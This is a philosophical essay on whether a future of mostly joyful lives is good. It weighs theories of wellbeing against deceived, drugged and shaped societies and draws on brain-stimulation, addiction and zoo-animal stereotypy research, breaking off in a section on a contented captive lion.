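# Is a Future of Mostly Joyful Human Lives a Good Outcome? Real Joy, Hollow Pleasure and the Bar for a Good Future

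## The question and four futures to test it on

In philosophy, wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. It includes more than health, and it can be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of someone in terrible, permanent agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what wellbeing consists in. A future consists largely of lives, so anyone judging whether a possible future would be good needs some view of what makes those lives go well.

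Suppose that in the long-term future most people are joyful and satisfied with their lives. Is that a good outcome? The answer may depend on where the joy comes from. People might be joyful because they believe false things, because a chemical keeps them that way, or because they were brought up to expect very little. They could feel exactly as good as people whose joy has none of these causes. The main theories of wellbeing disagree about whether joy of that kind should count, and for how much.

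The disagreement hardly matters for most practical purposes today. Money, education and health help people on any of the theories, and getting what they say they want mostly makes people feel better too. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that this agreement is an accident of present circumstances, and that it could end once a civilisation can design its own members. The paper imagines a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. If conscious experience is all that matters, such a future might be close to ideal, and a rich human future of striving and friendship might be a huge waste of resources. But if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, a future of happiness machines would lack almost everything of value.

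### Good for people, and good

A benefit to a person need not make the world better. In *Hedonism*, Heathwood (2013) notes that when an undeserving person receives a benefit, her life goes better, but it is at least conceivable that the world does not. He also cites the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who compared two universes with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable; in the other, the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first universe much better. Since the totals are equal, the difference must lie in who gets the pleasure and pain.

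To judge the joyful future, we have to ask how well the lives go for the people who live them, and whether anything else makes the outcome better or worse. Only a welfarist, who holds that wellbeing is the sole value, can stop after the first question. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* considers people whom a hidden "puppet master" steers without their knowledge, and holds that the manipulation would bear on how well humanity had done with its future. One could agree and still think that the manipulated people are no worse off.

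Some philosophers reject the distinction. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" adds nothing, because either the pleasure I get is good or my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every value judgement anyone might want to make. This reply seems right, because without "good for" it is hard even to say that a deceived man is doing badly in a world that is otherwise fine.

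### Pleasure, joy and life satisfaction

"Joyful and satisfied" combines different states, and a person can have one without the others. Pleasure is the broadest of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes an inclusive sense of the word that covers all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, even enjoying the taste of a cracker.

Joy here has the narrower meaning of felt positive emotion that engages the person, as distinct from a passing pleasant sensation like the one from the cracker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a deeply distressed woman who keeps herself so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, apart from a tearful breakdown in the odd quiet moment. By this definition, she has plenty of pleasure but not much joy. Some psychologists define joy more narrowly still. According to Watkins, Hutton and Emmons, people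 experience joy when they feel connected, or reconnected, to someone or something important. If they are right, joy typically involves a belief about the world, and that belief can be mistaken.

Life satisfaction is a person's own favourable judgement of their life as a whole, and it may not match how they feel. A suffering artist may wholeheartedly affirm a miserable life. A cancer patient may be more satisfied after the diagnosis because he now values gratitude and fortitude, yet still think himself worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness points out that the judgement also depends on people's standards. The citizens of one country might be satisfied with anything short of agony, while those of another have more of what they care about and are dissatisfied. Everyone in a future society could therefore say they are satisfied because their standards are low. Joy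 is the better thing to hold constant when comparing societies, though people's reports of it have problems too.

### Three theories of wellbeing

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Writers still use this division, for example in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). The three kinds of theory give different answers about Ned, a character from the encyclopedia's entry on happiness, who is happy although his wife and friends secretly hate him. When people talk of "fake pleasure", they usually mean pleasure like the kind Ned takes in their company, which he does feel but which rests on affection that doesn't exist.

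**Hedonism** is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go better or worse for the person living it. A hot bath after a cold walk is good for the bather because it is pleasant. So are falling in love, solving a problem and reading a novel, which hedonists usually recommend over baths because the pleasure lasts longer. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, a pleasure's value in itself depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, not on its source. A Benthamite can call a pleasure fake only when nobody feels it, as when someone smiles for a survey. Ned's evenings with his friends therefore count in full. If he is likely to find out, a Benthamite has reason to worry about him, but only because finding out would hurt him.

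The most famous objection to this result is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user a convincing illusion of any life they like. Some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism have tried to soften the result by revising the theory. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and so worth more at equal intensity and duration. Fred Feldman has described versions of hedonism in which the value of a pleasure depends on whether the thing that pleases the person is true. Heathwood notes that critics question whether these theories are still hedonism. Their complaint has force, because if truth makes a pleasure more valuable without making it more pleasant, then something other than pleasantness is good for people.

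**Desire theory** is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A woman who wants to run a marathon is better off when she runs one, whether or not she feels any pleasure at the finish. Parfit added a restriction, because people want many things that have little to do with their own lives. Suppose a man meets a sick stranger, strongly wants her to recover, and never hears of her again. If she recovers, that does not improve his life. In the version Parfit called the Success Theory, only desires about one's own life count, including the desire not to be deceived. Ned wants friends who like him. He has none, so he is worse off even if he never learns the truth.

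That verdict depends on what Ned happens to want. If he cared only for pleasant company and not for sincerity, he would lose nothing. A desire theorist also has to decide which desires to count, as Parfit showed with a story about a drug. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which is always at hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. If we simply added up fulfilled desires, we would have to conclude that whoever made you an addict made your life better. Parfit found this implausible and thought it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction.

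**Objective list theory** is the theory that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people in themselves, apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy. On this view, a grandmother who learns to read is better off for it, even apart from her enjoyment of books and even if learning was her daughter's idea. Parfit's sample list of goods also included moral goodness, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. His list of bad things included being betrayed, manipulated or deceived, and losing one's liberty or dignity. A list theorist can allow that Ned's enjoyment is worth something, but Ned lacks friendship, and being deceived is a further misfortune.

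Desire theorists and list theorists can thus agree that Ned is badly off but disagree about why. Desire theorists think deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while list theorists think its badness is the reason people do not want it. This difference matters when someone has strange desires. John Rawls imagined a man who knows he could do great and useful work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. On the Success Theory, counting grass could be the better life for him, but a list theorist will say that he is wasting his life. A society that could choose what its members want would make such cases common.

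Hedonists have a good argument against list theories of well-being. If a person has knowledge, friendship and great art in her life but is unmoved by all of it, it is hard to believe that these things are doing her any good. Hedonists conclude that enjoyment was the only good in them. Parfit pointed out that this reasoning assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps knowledge without enjoyment is worth little, and so is enjoyment without anything worth enjoying, but the two together are worth a great deal. He left the choice between theories open, but this composite view counts most heavily against a future of hollow joy. A list theorist might judge a deceived or drugged life to be somewhat worse for lacking other goods, while on the composite view even its joy may be worth almost nothing.

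### Four societies

Four imagined societies make these disagreements easier to examine. Each has ten billion people, of whom 95%, or 9.5 billion, report joy at +80 on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The other 5%, or 500 million, are at −60, which means their lives are very bad for them.

| Society | How the people live | Suspicion that a comparison with A isolates |
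|---|---|---|
| A | Free and informed, with real friends and projects | None: A is the baseline |
| B | Among friends and achievements that others stage without their knowledge | Joy may be worth less when it rests on a falsehood |
| C | On a drug that supplies the feeling | Joy may be worth less when nothing in the life gives rise to it |
| D | With wants that their upbringing or some alteration has cut down to what they are given | Contentment may be worth less when somebody arranged it |

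The numbers are made up for illustration, and no known instrument could produce such measurements. The +80 represents only joy. Treating it as the full value of a life for the person living it assumes hedonism, since on the other theories that life may be worth more than +80 to the person, or much less.

Because every society has the same figures, someone who thinks B is worse than A cannot put this down to how the people feel, how many there are, or how many are miserable. The comparisons also require that no two societies share a fault, so the people of C know about the drug, and nobody deceives or drugs the people of D.

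The match is still imperfect in one place. Someone in B believes a falsehood and also lacks friends, and these might be separate losses.

A resembles Moorhouse and MacAskill's "common-sense utopia", in which everyone is wonderfully happy, except that 500 million people in A are in misery. A critic could rank A above the other three societies and still deny that it is good enough.

### What an assessor has to decide

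Judging these societies involves several smaller questions, and their order matters to some extent. For example, the question of whether deception spoils the joy in B only arises if the people there feel any. The first five questions below are mainly about how well the joyful lives go for the people living them, and the last two are about the outcome as a whole.

1. Do the people feel the joy they report, and does it go deeper than pleasant sensation?
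2. What can an outsider learn about this from how they behave?
3. Is joy worth less to a person when it rests on deception or simulation?
4. Does it matter that somebody shaped the people to be content?
5. Does a joyful life without purpose or achievement lack something that its owner needs?
6. How much do 500 million miserable lives weigh against 9.5 billion joyful ones?
7. How good does a future have to be, and compared with what, before it counts as good?

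## Whether the people feel real pleasure, and how deep it goes

Pleasure is fake in the most literal sense when nobody feels it. A smile put on for a survey is an obvious example, but a person may also seek something out eagerly, protest when it is gone and say they like it, while feeling very little. Of the four societies, C is the most likely to contain such people, because its +80 rests on what people report while taking a drug, and a drug can make people want the next dose without giving them much pleasure when they take it. Brain-stimulation experiments and addiction research provide some evidence that this happens.

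### Buttons that people kept pressing

The experiments began when the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat in an open field kept returning to the spot where it had last received a quarter-second burst of current to its brain, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported on rats that could switch on the current themselves. The septal area lies in the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. Without current, a rat in Olds's pedal box stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in the way, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, the rate rose to 200 or more an hour. Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was somehow rewarding in itself, as NeuWrite West's *Olds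 & Milner, 1954* explains.

"Rewarding" here means that the animal works to get more. That behavior doesn't establish whether the rat enjoyed anything, and rats can't report what they feel.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, put electrodes into patients' brains. The best known of these patients is B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and chronic suicidal depression. Heath also hoped to make him heterosexual, which is one reason the work is now notorious. Heath gave B-19 a button that stimulated his septal region, and counted 1,200 presses on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. At 1,500 presses in a three-hour session, he was pressing about once every seven seconds. He protested each time Heath's team took the button away. He reported pleasure, alertness,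 warmth and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) adds euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

If we take those reports at face value, the button gave B-19 a good deal of pleasure, but other patients' experiences make this less clear. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with a built-in counter for seventeen weeks. He pressed the septal button more than any other. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it apart from any pleasure. Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will stimulate some regions frequently for reasons other than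 pleasure. In a further series of 54 patients, he reported that septal stimulation caused varying degrees of sexual arousal but never an orgasm. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, which recounts that series, notes that researchers still disagree about whether such stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more.

We therefore can't tell from the number of presses how much anyone enjoyed them. A man who presses every seven seconds may be having a wonderful time, or he may keep pressing because each press fails to give him what he wants. B-19's own words are better evidence, but we know them through a doctor who badly wanted the treatment to work.

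Still, electrodes do sometimes seem to produce real pleasure. Surgeons have also stimulated the septal area to relieve severe pain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that 12 of one surgeon's 19 patients got partial relief, and that stronger current brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, two patients described happiness when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. One laughed that he "could do this all day" while picturing places from his childhood. The other felt some euphoria and was happier than he had been since the monitoring started. Two patients are very few, but their responses suggest that a purely physical intervention can make people feel happy, as C's drug would have to do.

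### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues explain how a person or animal could keep pressing without feeling pleasure. They distinguish two things that are ordinarily lumped together as "reward", and put the name of each in quotation marks to show that it is a technical term. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives, and "wanting" is the pull that draws attention to the reward and moves a person or animal to go and get it. The two usually rise and fall together, since people mostly want what they like.

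"Wanting" relies on a large brain system that uses dopamine. "Liking" relies on a few small areas, which Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots, and on other chemistry, some of which involves opioid receptors. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes pleasure as a "gloss" that the brain adds to a mere sensation, such as a sweet taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls the liking circuit fragile and the wanting system robust, and suggests that this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

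Addiction is the clearest case of "wanting" without pleasure. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains that an addict's "wanting" can be extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving any pleasure, and even when the addict recognises that it does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure mentions cocaine users in withdrawal, who crave the drug without any euphoria. Observations like these led several scientists to give up the idea that dopamine activity is pleasure, including some who had championed it. Some researchers now think that the septal button in Heath's experiments also mostly produced "wanting".

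Researchers still use the distinction, and *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, applies it to food. It attributes "liking" and "wanting" to distinct but overlapping circuits, so the sight or smell of a rich food can make people eat more of it without a matching rise in enjoyment. An important weakness of the evidence for hotspots is that most of it comes from invasive experiments on rodents, where scientists have to infer "liking" from the animals' expressions and choices. According to the encyclopedia, the emerging picture is of flexible networks whose activity changes with circumstances, rather than a single pleasure centre. Nobody could yet tell from a brain whether someone in C is really at +80.

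Some "wanting" may also be real pleasure. A Buddhist commentary that the encyclopedia cites compares a hot, weary traveller who catches sight of a pool in a shady wood with one who is bathing in it or resting afterwards. The commentary ranks bathing and resting higher, but it describes the first traveller's eagerness as joyful. A life with some pursuit in it may well be pleasant throughout. The people to worry about in C are those who keep pursuing things they never get to enjoy.

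### A feeling or an attitude

Whether people in C feel real pleasure depends on what pleasure is. John Locke thought of it as a simple feeling that we know only by having it. On this felt-quality account, C's drug gives people real pleasure if it produces that feeling strongly enough, whatever they are doing or thinking about at the time.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for such a feeling in his own pleasures and could not find one that they all shared. It does seem odd that eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo should feel alike in some respect. Defenders of the account reply that pleasures might belong to one family of feelings even if they differ as much as red and blue, which are both colours but look nothing like each other. They also reply that people may be bad at observing their own pleasure, because inspecting it seems to weaken it. If so,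 Sidgwick's failure to find the feeling is weak evidence that it isn't there.

On a rival account, pleasure is an attitude of enjoying something or being pleased about it. Fred Feldman, who holds that no feeling is essential to pleasure, compares this attitude to belief. People can believe all sorts of things, and each counts as a belief because of the attitude they take to it. In the same way, the hamburger and the Shakespeare need only have in common that somebody is pleased with them. Feldman also devised a form of hedonism that discounts pleasure taken in falsehoods.

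His account has trouble explaining the pleasure of a nap or of a good mood that isn't about anything. It also seems to require sophisticated thoughts in babies and puppies, which plainly enjoy themselves. The encyclopedia adds that depression dulls pleasure in general and antidepressants can restore it, whereas no illness removes all of a person's beliefs while leaving other such attitudes intact, and no drug brings them back. These facts are easier to explain if pleasure is closer to a mood than to a belief.

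The two accounts can differ on whether a drug gives people pleasure. Suppose a drug makes people pleased that they are alive and that their neighbours are well, but with no warmth or lightness at all. They have pleasure on Feldman's account but not on the felt-quality account. They certainly lack joy, which is by definition a felt emotion, yet they would sincerely tell an interviewer that they were pleased with their lives. Now suppose another drug fills people with bliss that isn't about anything. All of that bliss counts as pleasure on the felt-quality account. Feldman can count it too, provided that people enjoy the bliss itself, because he allows that people can be pleased with sensations.

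A real drug might blur this contrast, since people are not good at telling where their good feelings come from. In experiments the encyclopedia describes, people liked a drink more if they had unknowingly seen a photograph of a smiling face before trying it. Some of the good feeling from the face had carried over to the drink. In C, the drug's cheer could similarly carry over to breakfast or the neighbours. People would then enjoy their friends' company, and truthfully say so, although they would not enjoy it without the drug.

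### Shallow pleasures and deeper moods

A person may feel a pleasure but hardly be affected by it. The philosopher Daniel Haybron built a theory of happiness on this observation. In *Happiness and pleasure* (2001), he argued that hedonists count too much as happiness when they equate it with pleasure, because many pleasures make nobody happier. The taste of a cracker is pleasant, but someone who is miserable before eating it will be just as miserable afterwards.

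On Haybron's emotional state theory, happiness is a person's broader emotional condition. Lorraine Besser explains depth by distinguishing central states from peripheral ones, which may feel good without having a lasting effect on how happy someone is. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (2022), Haybron also describes being happy as consisting substantially in dispositions, such as a tendency to be in a relaxed or cheerful mood. Suppose two women waiting for a bus both feel fine, but if the bus is late, one will shrug and the other will be furious for the rest of the day. On Haybron's theory, the first may well be happier even if the bus arrives on time.

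So it matters what C's drug does. If each dose brings a pleasant rush but leaves people tense and irritable underneath, they have pleasure without happiness in Haybron's sense. If the drug changes their underlying mood, so that they are relaxed, cheerful and quick to recover from setbacks, they seem to have what he calls happiness, and its chemical origin does not disqualify it. That would not prove that they were doing well in every respect. Haybron distinguishes happiness from wellbeing, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2008 book, *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*.

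Rossi (2018), who is sympathetic to the theory, argues that it should count sensory pleasures as part of happiness, because they are similar enough to emotions, and should not count mood propensities at all. If he is right about pleasures, even a rush makes the people of C somewhat happier. His point about propensities affects another possible version of C, where people feel wonderful every day but their mood would collapse within an hour of missing a dose. Some of Heath's patients were like this. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes people almost catatonic with despair who smiled, talked and even giggled while the current was on, and whose symptoms came back when it stopped. The possibility of collapse would be a reason to guard the supply very carefully, but if the supply never fails, it is hard to see why that possibility should make today's good mood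 worth much less.

### Mill's higher pleasures

Long before anyone studied mood, critics complained that hedonism valued shallow pleasure and called it a doctrine "worthy only of swine", as John Stuart Mill reports in "What Utilitarianism Is", a chapter of *Utilitarianism*. Followers of the Greek hedonist Epicurus replied that the critics were the ones insulting human beings, by assuming that people could enjoy only what pigs enjoy. A follower of Jeremy Bentham can add that poetry usually produces more pleasure in the end than a children's game. Mill agreed, but he thought hedonists could also argue that a pleasure of higher quality can be worth more than a lower one, however long or intense the lower one is.

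Mill would decide which of two pleasures is higher by asking competent judges, meaning people who have experienced both. A pleasure is the higher one if all or almost all of them prefer it, would put up with more discontent to have it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. In a passage included in MIT Open Learning Library's *Reading for Lecture 2*, he claims that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, and that no intelligent person would agree to be a fool.

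Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to *Utilitarianism*, shows that a pleasure can only be "higher" in comparison with another. He would choose the taste of a good cappuccino over any amount of pleasure from scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino. The cappuccino is therefore a higher pleasure than scratching but a lower one than philosophy.

Crisp also devised a test case for the idea. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice between two. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel wants to get rid of the oyster life, so it will make that life as long as you like.

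If Bentham is right that only intensity and duration matter, a long enough life as an oyster must be better for you than Haydn's life. Suppose one year of Haydn's life contains as much pleasure as 10,000 years of the oyster's. Haydn's 77 years then equal 770,000 oyster years, so an oyster that lives for 800,000 years has more pleasure in total than Haydn. With a bigger ratio, the oyster would just have to live longer. Boredom wouldn't lower the oyster's total, because it enjoys its ten millionth bask as much as its first.

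Many people would still choose Haydn's life, however long an oyster life the angel offered. Mill can agree with them. On his view, one of Haydn's great pleasures, such as conducting his *Oxford Symphony* when he received his degree, could be worth more than any amount of oyster pleasure. If Haydn's pleasures were only a million times better because of their quality, a long enough oyster life would still match them, so Mill needs a difference in value that no quantity can make up. Crisp sees a puzzle in that. If pleasures were lined up from the most bodily to the most intellectual, each only slightly different from the one before, a small difference between two neighbours would somewhere have to make an infinite difference in value.

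Some people accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. Their position is not absurd, and the same problem arises for any theory that puts all the goods of a life on a single scale, including some objective list theories. The people of C are also unlike the oyster. They live ordinary human lives and feel intense joy, so their +80 doesn't depend on adding up millions of years of faint pleasure. Mill's argument counts against C only if the drug has replaced better kinds of pleasure with worse ones.

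Mill's judges may not be able to tell us whether it has. Crisp reads Mill as treating their preferences as evidence, so they can be mistaken. Research on "wanting" gives a reason to distrust them about drugs in particular. A competent judge must have taken C's drug, and taking it may have left her with a craving. If B-19 had chosen his button over a good novel, his choice would not have shown that he enjoyed the button more. People who have taken the drug all their lives have nothing to compare it with, which also makes them less reliable judges.

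### Whether Mill is still a hedonist

Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and several others argued that Mill could not consistently accept both hedonism and higher pleasures. If pleasures are good only because they are pleasant, then enough of a lower pleasure must match a higher one, and Mill's view is no different from Bentham's. If higher pleasures are better for some other reason, such as being noble or developing a person's abilities, Mill has given up hedonism.

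Crisp thinks Mill can say that a noble pleasure is better because its nobility makes it more pleasant, so pleasantness is still the only thing that makes an experience good. Duration works in a similar way. Nobody supposes that lasting four minutes is good in itself, but a pleasure that lasts four minutes is worth more than the same pleasure lasting one, because it contains more pleasantness. If asked why nobility makes a pleasure more pleasant, Mill can answer that it just does, and Bentham has to give the same kind of answer about intensity.

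The reply is consistent, but it uses "pleasant" in a much broader sense than usual. For Bentham, pleasantness was something a person could notice in a sensation. Mill would have to say that two people whose joy is equally strong and lasts equally long may still differ in how pleasant their lives are. He would then reject the claim that A and C are both at +80, since that figure would leave out quality. Crisp also asks why nobility, if it can add so much to a pleasure, should add nothing to an experience that nobody enjoys. He concludes that many things besides enjoyment make lives better, including some of the properties Mill mentioned. This seems the more natural view for anyone who prefers Haydn's life at any length.

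Crisp raises the same difficulty for the composite view Parfit described. Its defenders need to explain why knowledge is valuable only when someone enjoys it. Until they do, the claim that drugged joy is worth almost nothing by itself rests mainly on intuitions about cases.

### Which drugs would give C real joy

Suppose first that C's drug acts mainly on "wanting". People queue for it, protest if it runs out and may even call it wonderful, because they mistake the end of a craving for joy. The +80 is then wrong because the joy is missing, and a hedonist should reject this version of C as firmly as anyone else. The drug that makes people pleased with their lives without any accompanying feeling also fails, at least as a source of joy, although Feldman would say it gives them pleasure.

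A drug that gives a pleasant haze, like soma in *Brave New World*, is different because people do feel something good. Bentham would count every minute of it. Haybron would say it doesn't make them happy unless it reaches their underlying mood, and Mill would object if the haze crowded out music and conversation. The pleasure is real, even if it is reasonable to call it hollow. But a haze probably couldn't amount to +80 of joy, because joy that strong has to engage the person who feels it.

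The last possibility is a drug that lifts people's underlying mood and leaves their minds clear. They read, argue and fall in love with great pleasure. They feel real joy, and it is deep in Haybron's sense. Mill would have little objection either, since they still have the higher pleasures. This is the version of C to compare with A, because it is the only one in which people feel as good as the scale indicates. Someone who still finds their joy hollow must be objecting to where it comes from. Perhaps a woman in this society would be as cheerful at her brother's funeral as she was at his wedding, so that her joy, though real on both days, would have very little to do with him.

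## What a pacing lion shows about judging welfare

An outsider who wants to know how the people of C are really doing can watch how they behave. The outsider can't feel their joy or yet measure it with a brain scan, and has some reason to doubt what they report. Zoo visitors already judge animals by their behavior, because animals can't report how they feel.

### The lion in the zoo

A lion in a zoo has regular meals, a vet and no enemies. It walks along the fence, turns at the same spot and walks back, for hours. Most visitors conclude that something is wrong, though few could say what a lion needs apart from food and safety. The hosts of the podcast Reimagining Psychology react the same way to a tiger that repeats one loop every thirty seconds, and one of them says that nobody needs a degree in zoology to see the problem.

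The example can support two claims about human futures. One is that comfort is not enough. If a lion can have everything on its keeper's checklist and still do badly, perhaps people with plenty of food, medicine and safety can too. The other, more reassuring claim is that we can perhaps judge a human future without a full theory of wellbeing, just as visitors can judge the lion without a full theory of lion welfare. If the people in that future are joyful and do nothing comparable to pacing, we would have good reason to think they are doing well.

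A comfortable lion that paces is probably frustrated or bored, and a hedonist can agree that this is bad for the lion. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that comfort guarantees joy, but not a reason to doubt that joy is enough for a good life. To challenge that second claim, a critic would need an example of a lion that feels fine but is still badly off.

The reassuring claim depends on whether animals that are doing badly usually pace and animals that are doing well usually don't. Biologists have studied this for decades, and their findings are less clear-cut than the visitors' verdict.

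### Which carnivores pace

Pacing is a form of stereotypy, repetitive and unvarying behaviour with no apparent function. Horses show other forms, such as biting the edge of the stall or swaying from side to side. Mason and Latham (2004) estimated in *Can't stop, won't stop* that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals show stereotypy.

Some species are much more prone to pacing than others, and the zoologists Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason used those differences to look for its causes. For *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (Clubb and Mason, 2003), they considered 35 species, including lions, cheetahs, bears and mink, according to Science News' *Carnivores in Captivity*. They compared the size of each species' range, taken from published field studies, with reports on some 300 captive animals from zoos and fur farms. Species that range widely in the wild paced more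 in captivity and lost more of their infants. Lions were among the wide-ranging species, as Scientific American reported, and a typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth of the size of the bear's minimum home range. How much a species depends on hunting made no apparent difference, though many people had assumed that caged carnivores pace because they can't hunt.

The finding about pacing has held up better than the finding about infants. In *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*, Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016) added a decade of new studies to the original dataset, which they count as 33 species. They kept only species with data on at least five stereotypic animals, which left 23 species and 417 animals. Depending on the species, affected animals spent from less than 1% to about 55% of their time on stereotypies. Large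 home ranges again predicted more pacing. So did long chases during hunts, which gave some support to the old idea about hunting, although very few species had data on chases. The link with infant deaths did not reappear, and the team could not tell whether the original result or the new one was wrong. Infant deaths had been separate evidence that the species that pace most are also doing badly in other ways.

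Researchers tend to pick animals that show stereotypy, which would exaggerate how common it is, so the team left out animals that showed none. The results therefore show how much the affected animals pace, but they don't show what proportion of zoo lions pace at all.

The latest reanalysis suggests that wide-ranging carnivores do poorly in zoos because of their itinerant way of life more than the size of their ranges. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, used data on 456 pacing animals from 27 species and on 13,518 zoo births from 42 species. They divided the distance a species travels in a day by the distance around its yearly range, treated as a circle. A red fox scores 1.17, so it travels further in a day than the distance around its range. A wolf scores 0.08 and a giant panda 0.04. Species with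 low scores are itinerant, living in one part of their range for a while and then moving to another.

These itinerant species paced the most. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in pacing between species, or 44% without polar bears, which are an extreme case. Range size on its own accounted for only 18%. The ratio also predicted deaths among the young, but without polar bears it accounted for only 16% of the variation in those deaths.

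So a larger cage might not help much. An itinerant animal regularly decides when to leave and where to settle next, and it keeps meeting unfamiliar places. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that such animals may need more control over their surroundings, more novelty or harder problems to solve, but nobody has tested which of these works best. According to *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals*, 79% of the studies of enrichment (changes to an enclosure that give the animals more to do) for land carnivores concerned food or artificial prey. Bandeli and colleagues note that feeding enrichment cuts pacing by only about half on average. Food may still matter a good deal, since the expert panel in the tiger review ranked foraging as the top psychological priority for Amur tigers, with walking and exploring also ranked high.

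The visitors at the fence could tell that something was wrong, but many of them would have misidentified the problem. We may be able to notice that an animal is doing badly without a theory of welfare, but we need something closer to one to help it. The same would be true of people. If the members of a future society seemed restless, its planners might offer them better entertainment when the problem was that they had no say in how they lived.

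### Pacers and their cage-mates

Mason and Latham surveyed studies that recorded stereotypy, such as pacing, alongside other measures of welfare to see how reliably it indicates poor welfare. They found that about 68% of the situations that cause or increase stereotypy also reduce welfare. So if many lions pace in one zoo and hardly any in another, welfare is probably worse in the first zoo.

But among animals that share the same poor conditions, about 60% of accounts linked more stereotypy with better welfare, and only about 20% linked it with worse. A lion that lies in the corner all day may be worse off than one that paces in the same enclosure.

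These results are compatible. If many people in a town are carrying umbrellas, it is probably raining there, but those with umbrellas are drier than those without. Likewise, a barren cage might make every animal's life worse and drive many of them to pace, and pacing might then bring some relief. Mason and Latham describe two ways it could help. A pacing lion gets to walk, which may be part of what it wanted, so the pacing is a kind of "do-it-yourself enrichment". Repetition may also be soothing in itself, as a mantra is for some people.

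They also describe two processes that make pacing a poor guide to how an animal is doing now. Pacing can become a habit that continues after its cause has gone. It can also come from a general difficulty in stopping actions. Mason (1991), in *Stereotypies*, had already noted that some stereotypies have little to do with the present environment and reflect past hardship that damaged the nervous system. Faunalytics' *Lifetime Hardship Predicts Repetitive Behavior In Macaques* describes a study that looked at pacing, rocking and hair-plucking as signs of monkeys' cumulative lifetime stress. So a lion in an excellent enclosure might pace because of how it lived as a cub.

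Animals that pace are not always better off than those that don't. *Effect of cage-induced stereotypies on measures of affective state and recurrent perseveration* reports on 84 female mice of two strains that learned to expect something good in some arms of a maze and something bad in others. The researchers then opened new arms with ambiguous cues. An animal in a low mood tends to treat such a cue as a sign of something bad. In one strain, the mice with the most stereotypy were more pessimistic. This test measures mood more directly than most, though the study doesn't establish whether the low mood caused the stereotypy.

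Some pacing may even be a good sign. Atlas Obscura's *How To Tell If a Lion Is Happy* describes tigers that pace and keep looking at a trail they are about to enter. They may be enjoying the prospect, like the hot traveller who catches sight of a pool. But a tiger that spends all day in anticipation may not have enough to look forward to.

The reassuring claim is harder to reconcile with animals that do badly but never pace. Kroshko and colleagues point out that some individuals and species respond to stress by becoming inactive instead. They conclude that stereotypy indicates poor welfare but that its absence doesn't guarantee good welfare. Mason and Latham similarly advise keepers always to take stereotypy seriously as a warning, but never to rely on it alone or assume that animals without it are doing well.

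### A contented lion that never hunts

Suppose a captive lion doesn't pace or mope. It eats the meat that arrives every afternoon, sleeps in the sun and seems to feel fine. It has never hunted and never will. A critic of joyful futures needs an example like this, but scientists who study animal welfare don't agree on whether such a lion is doing well.

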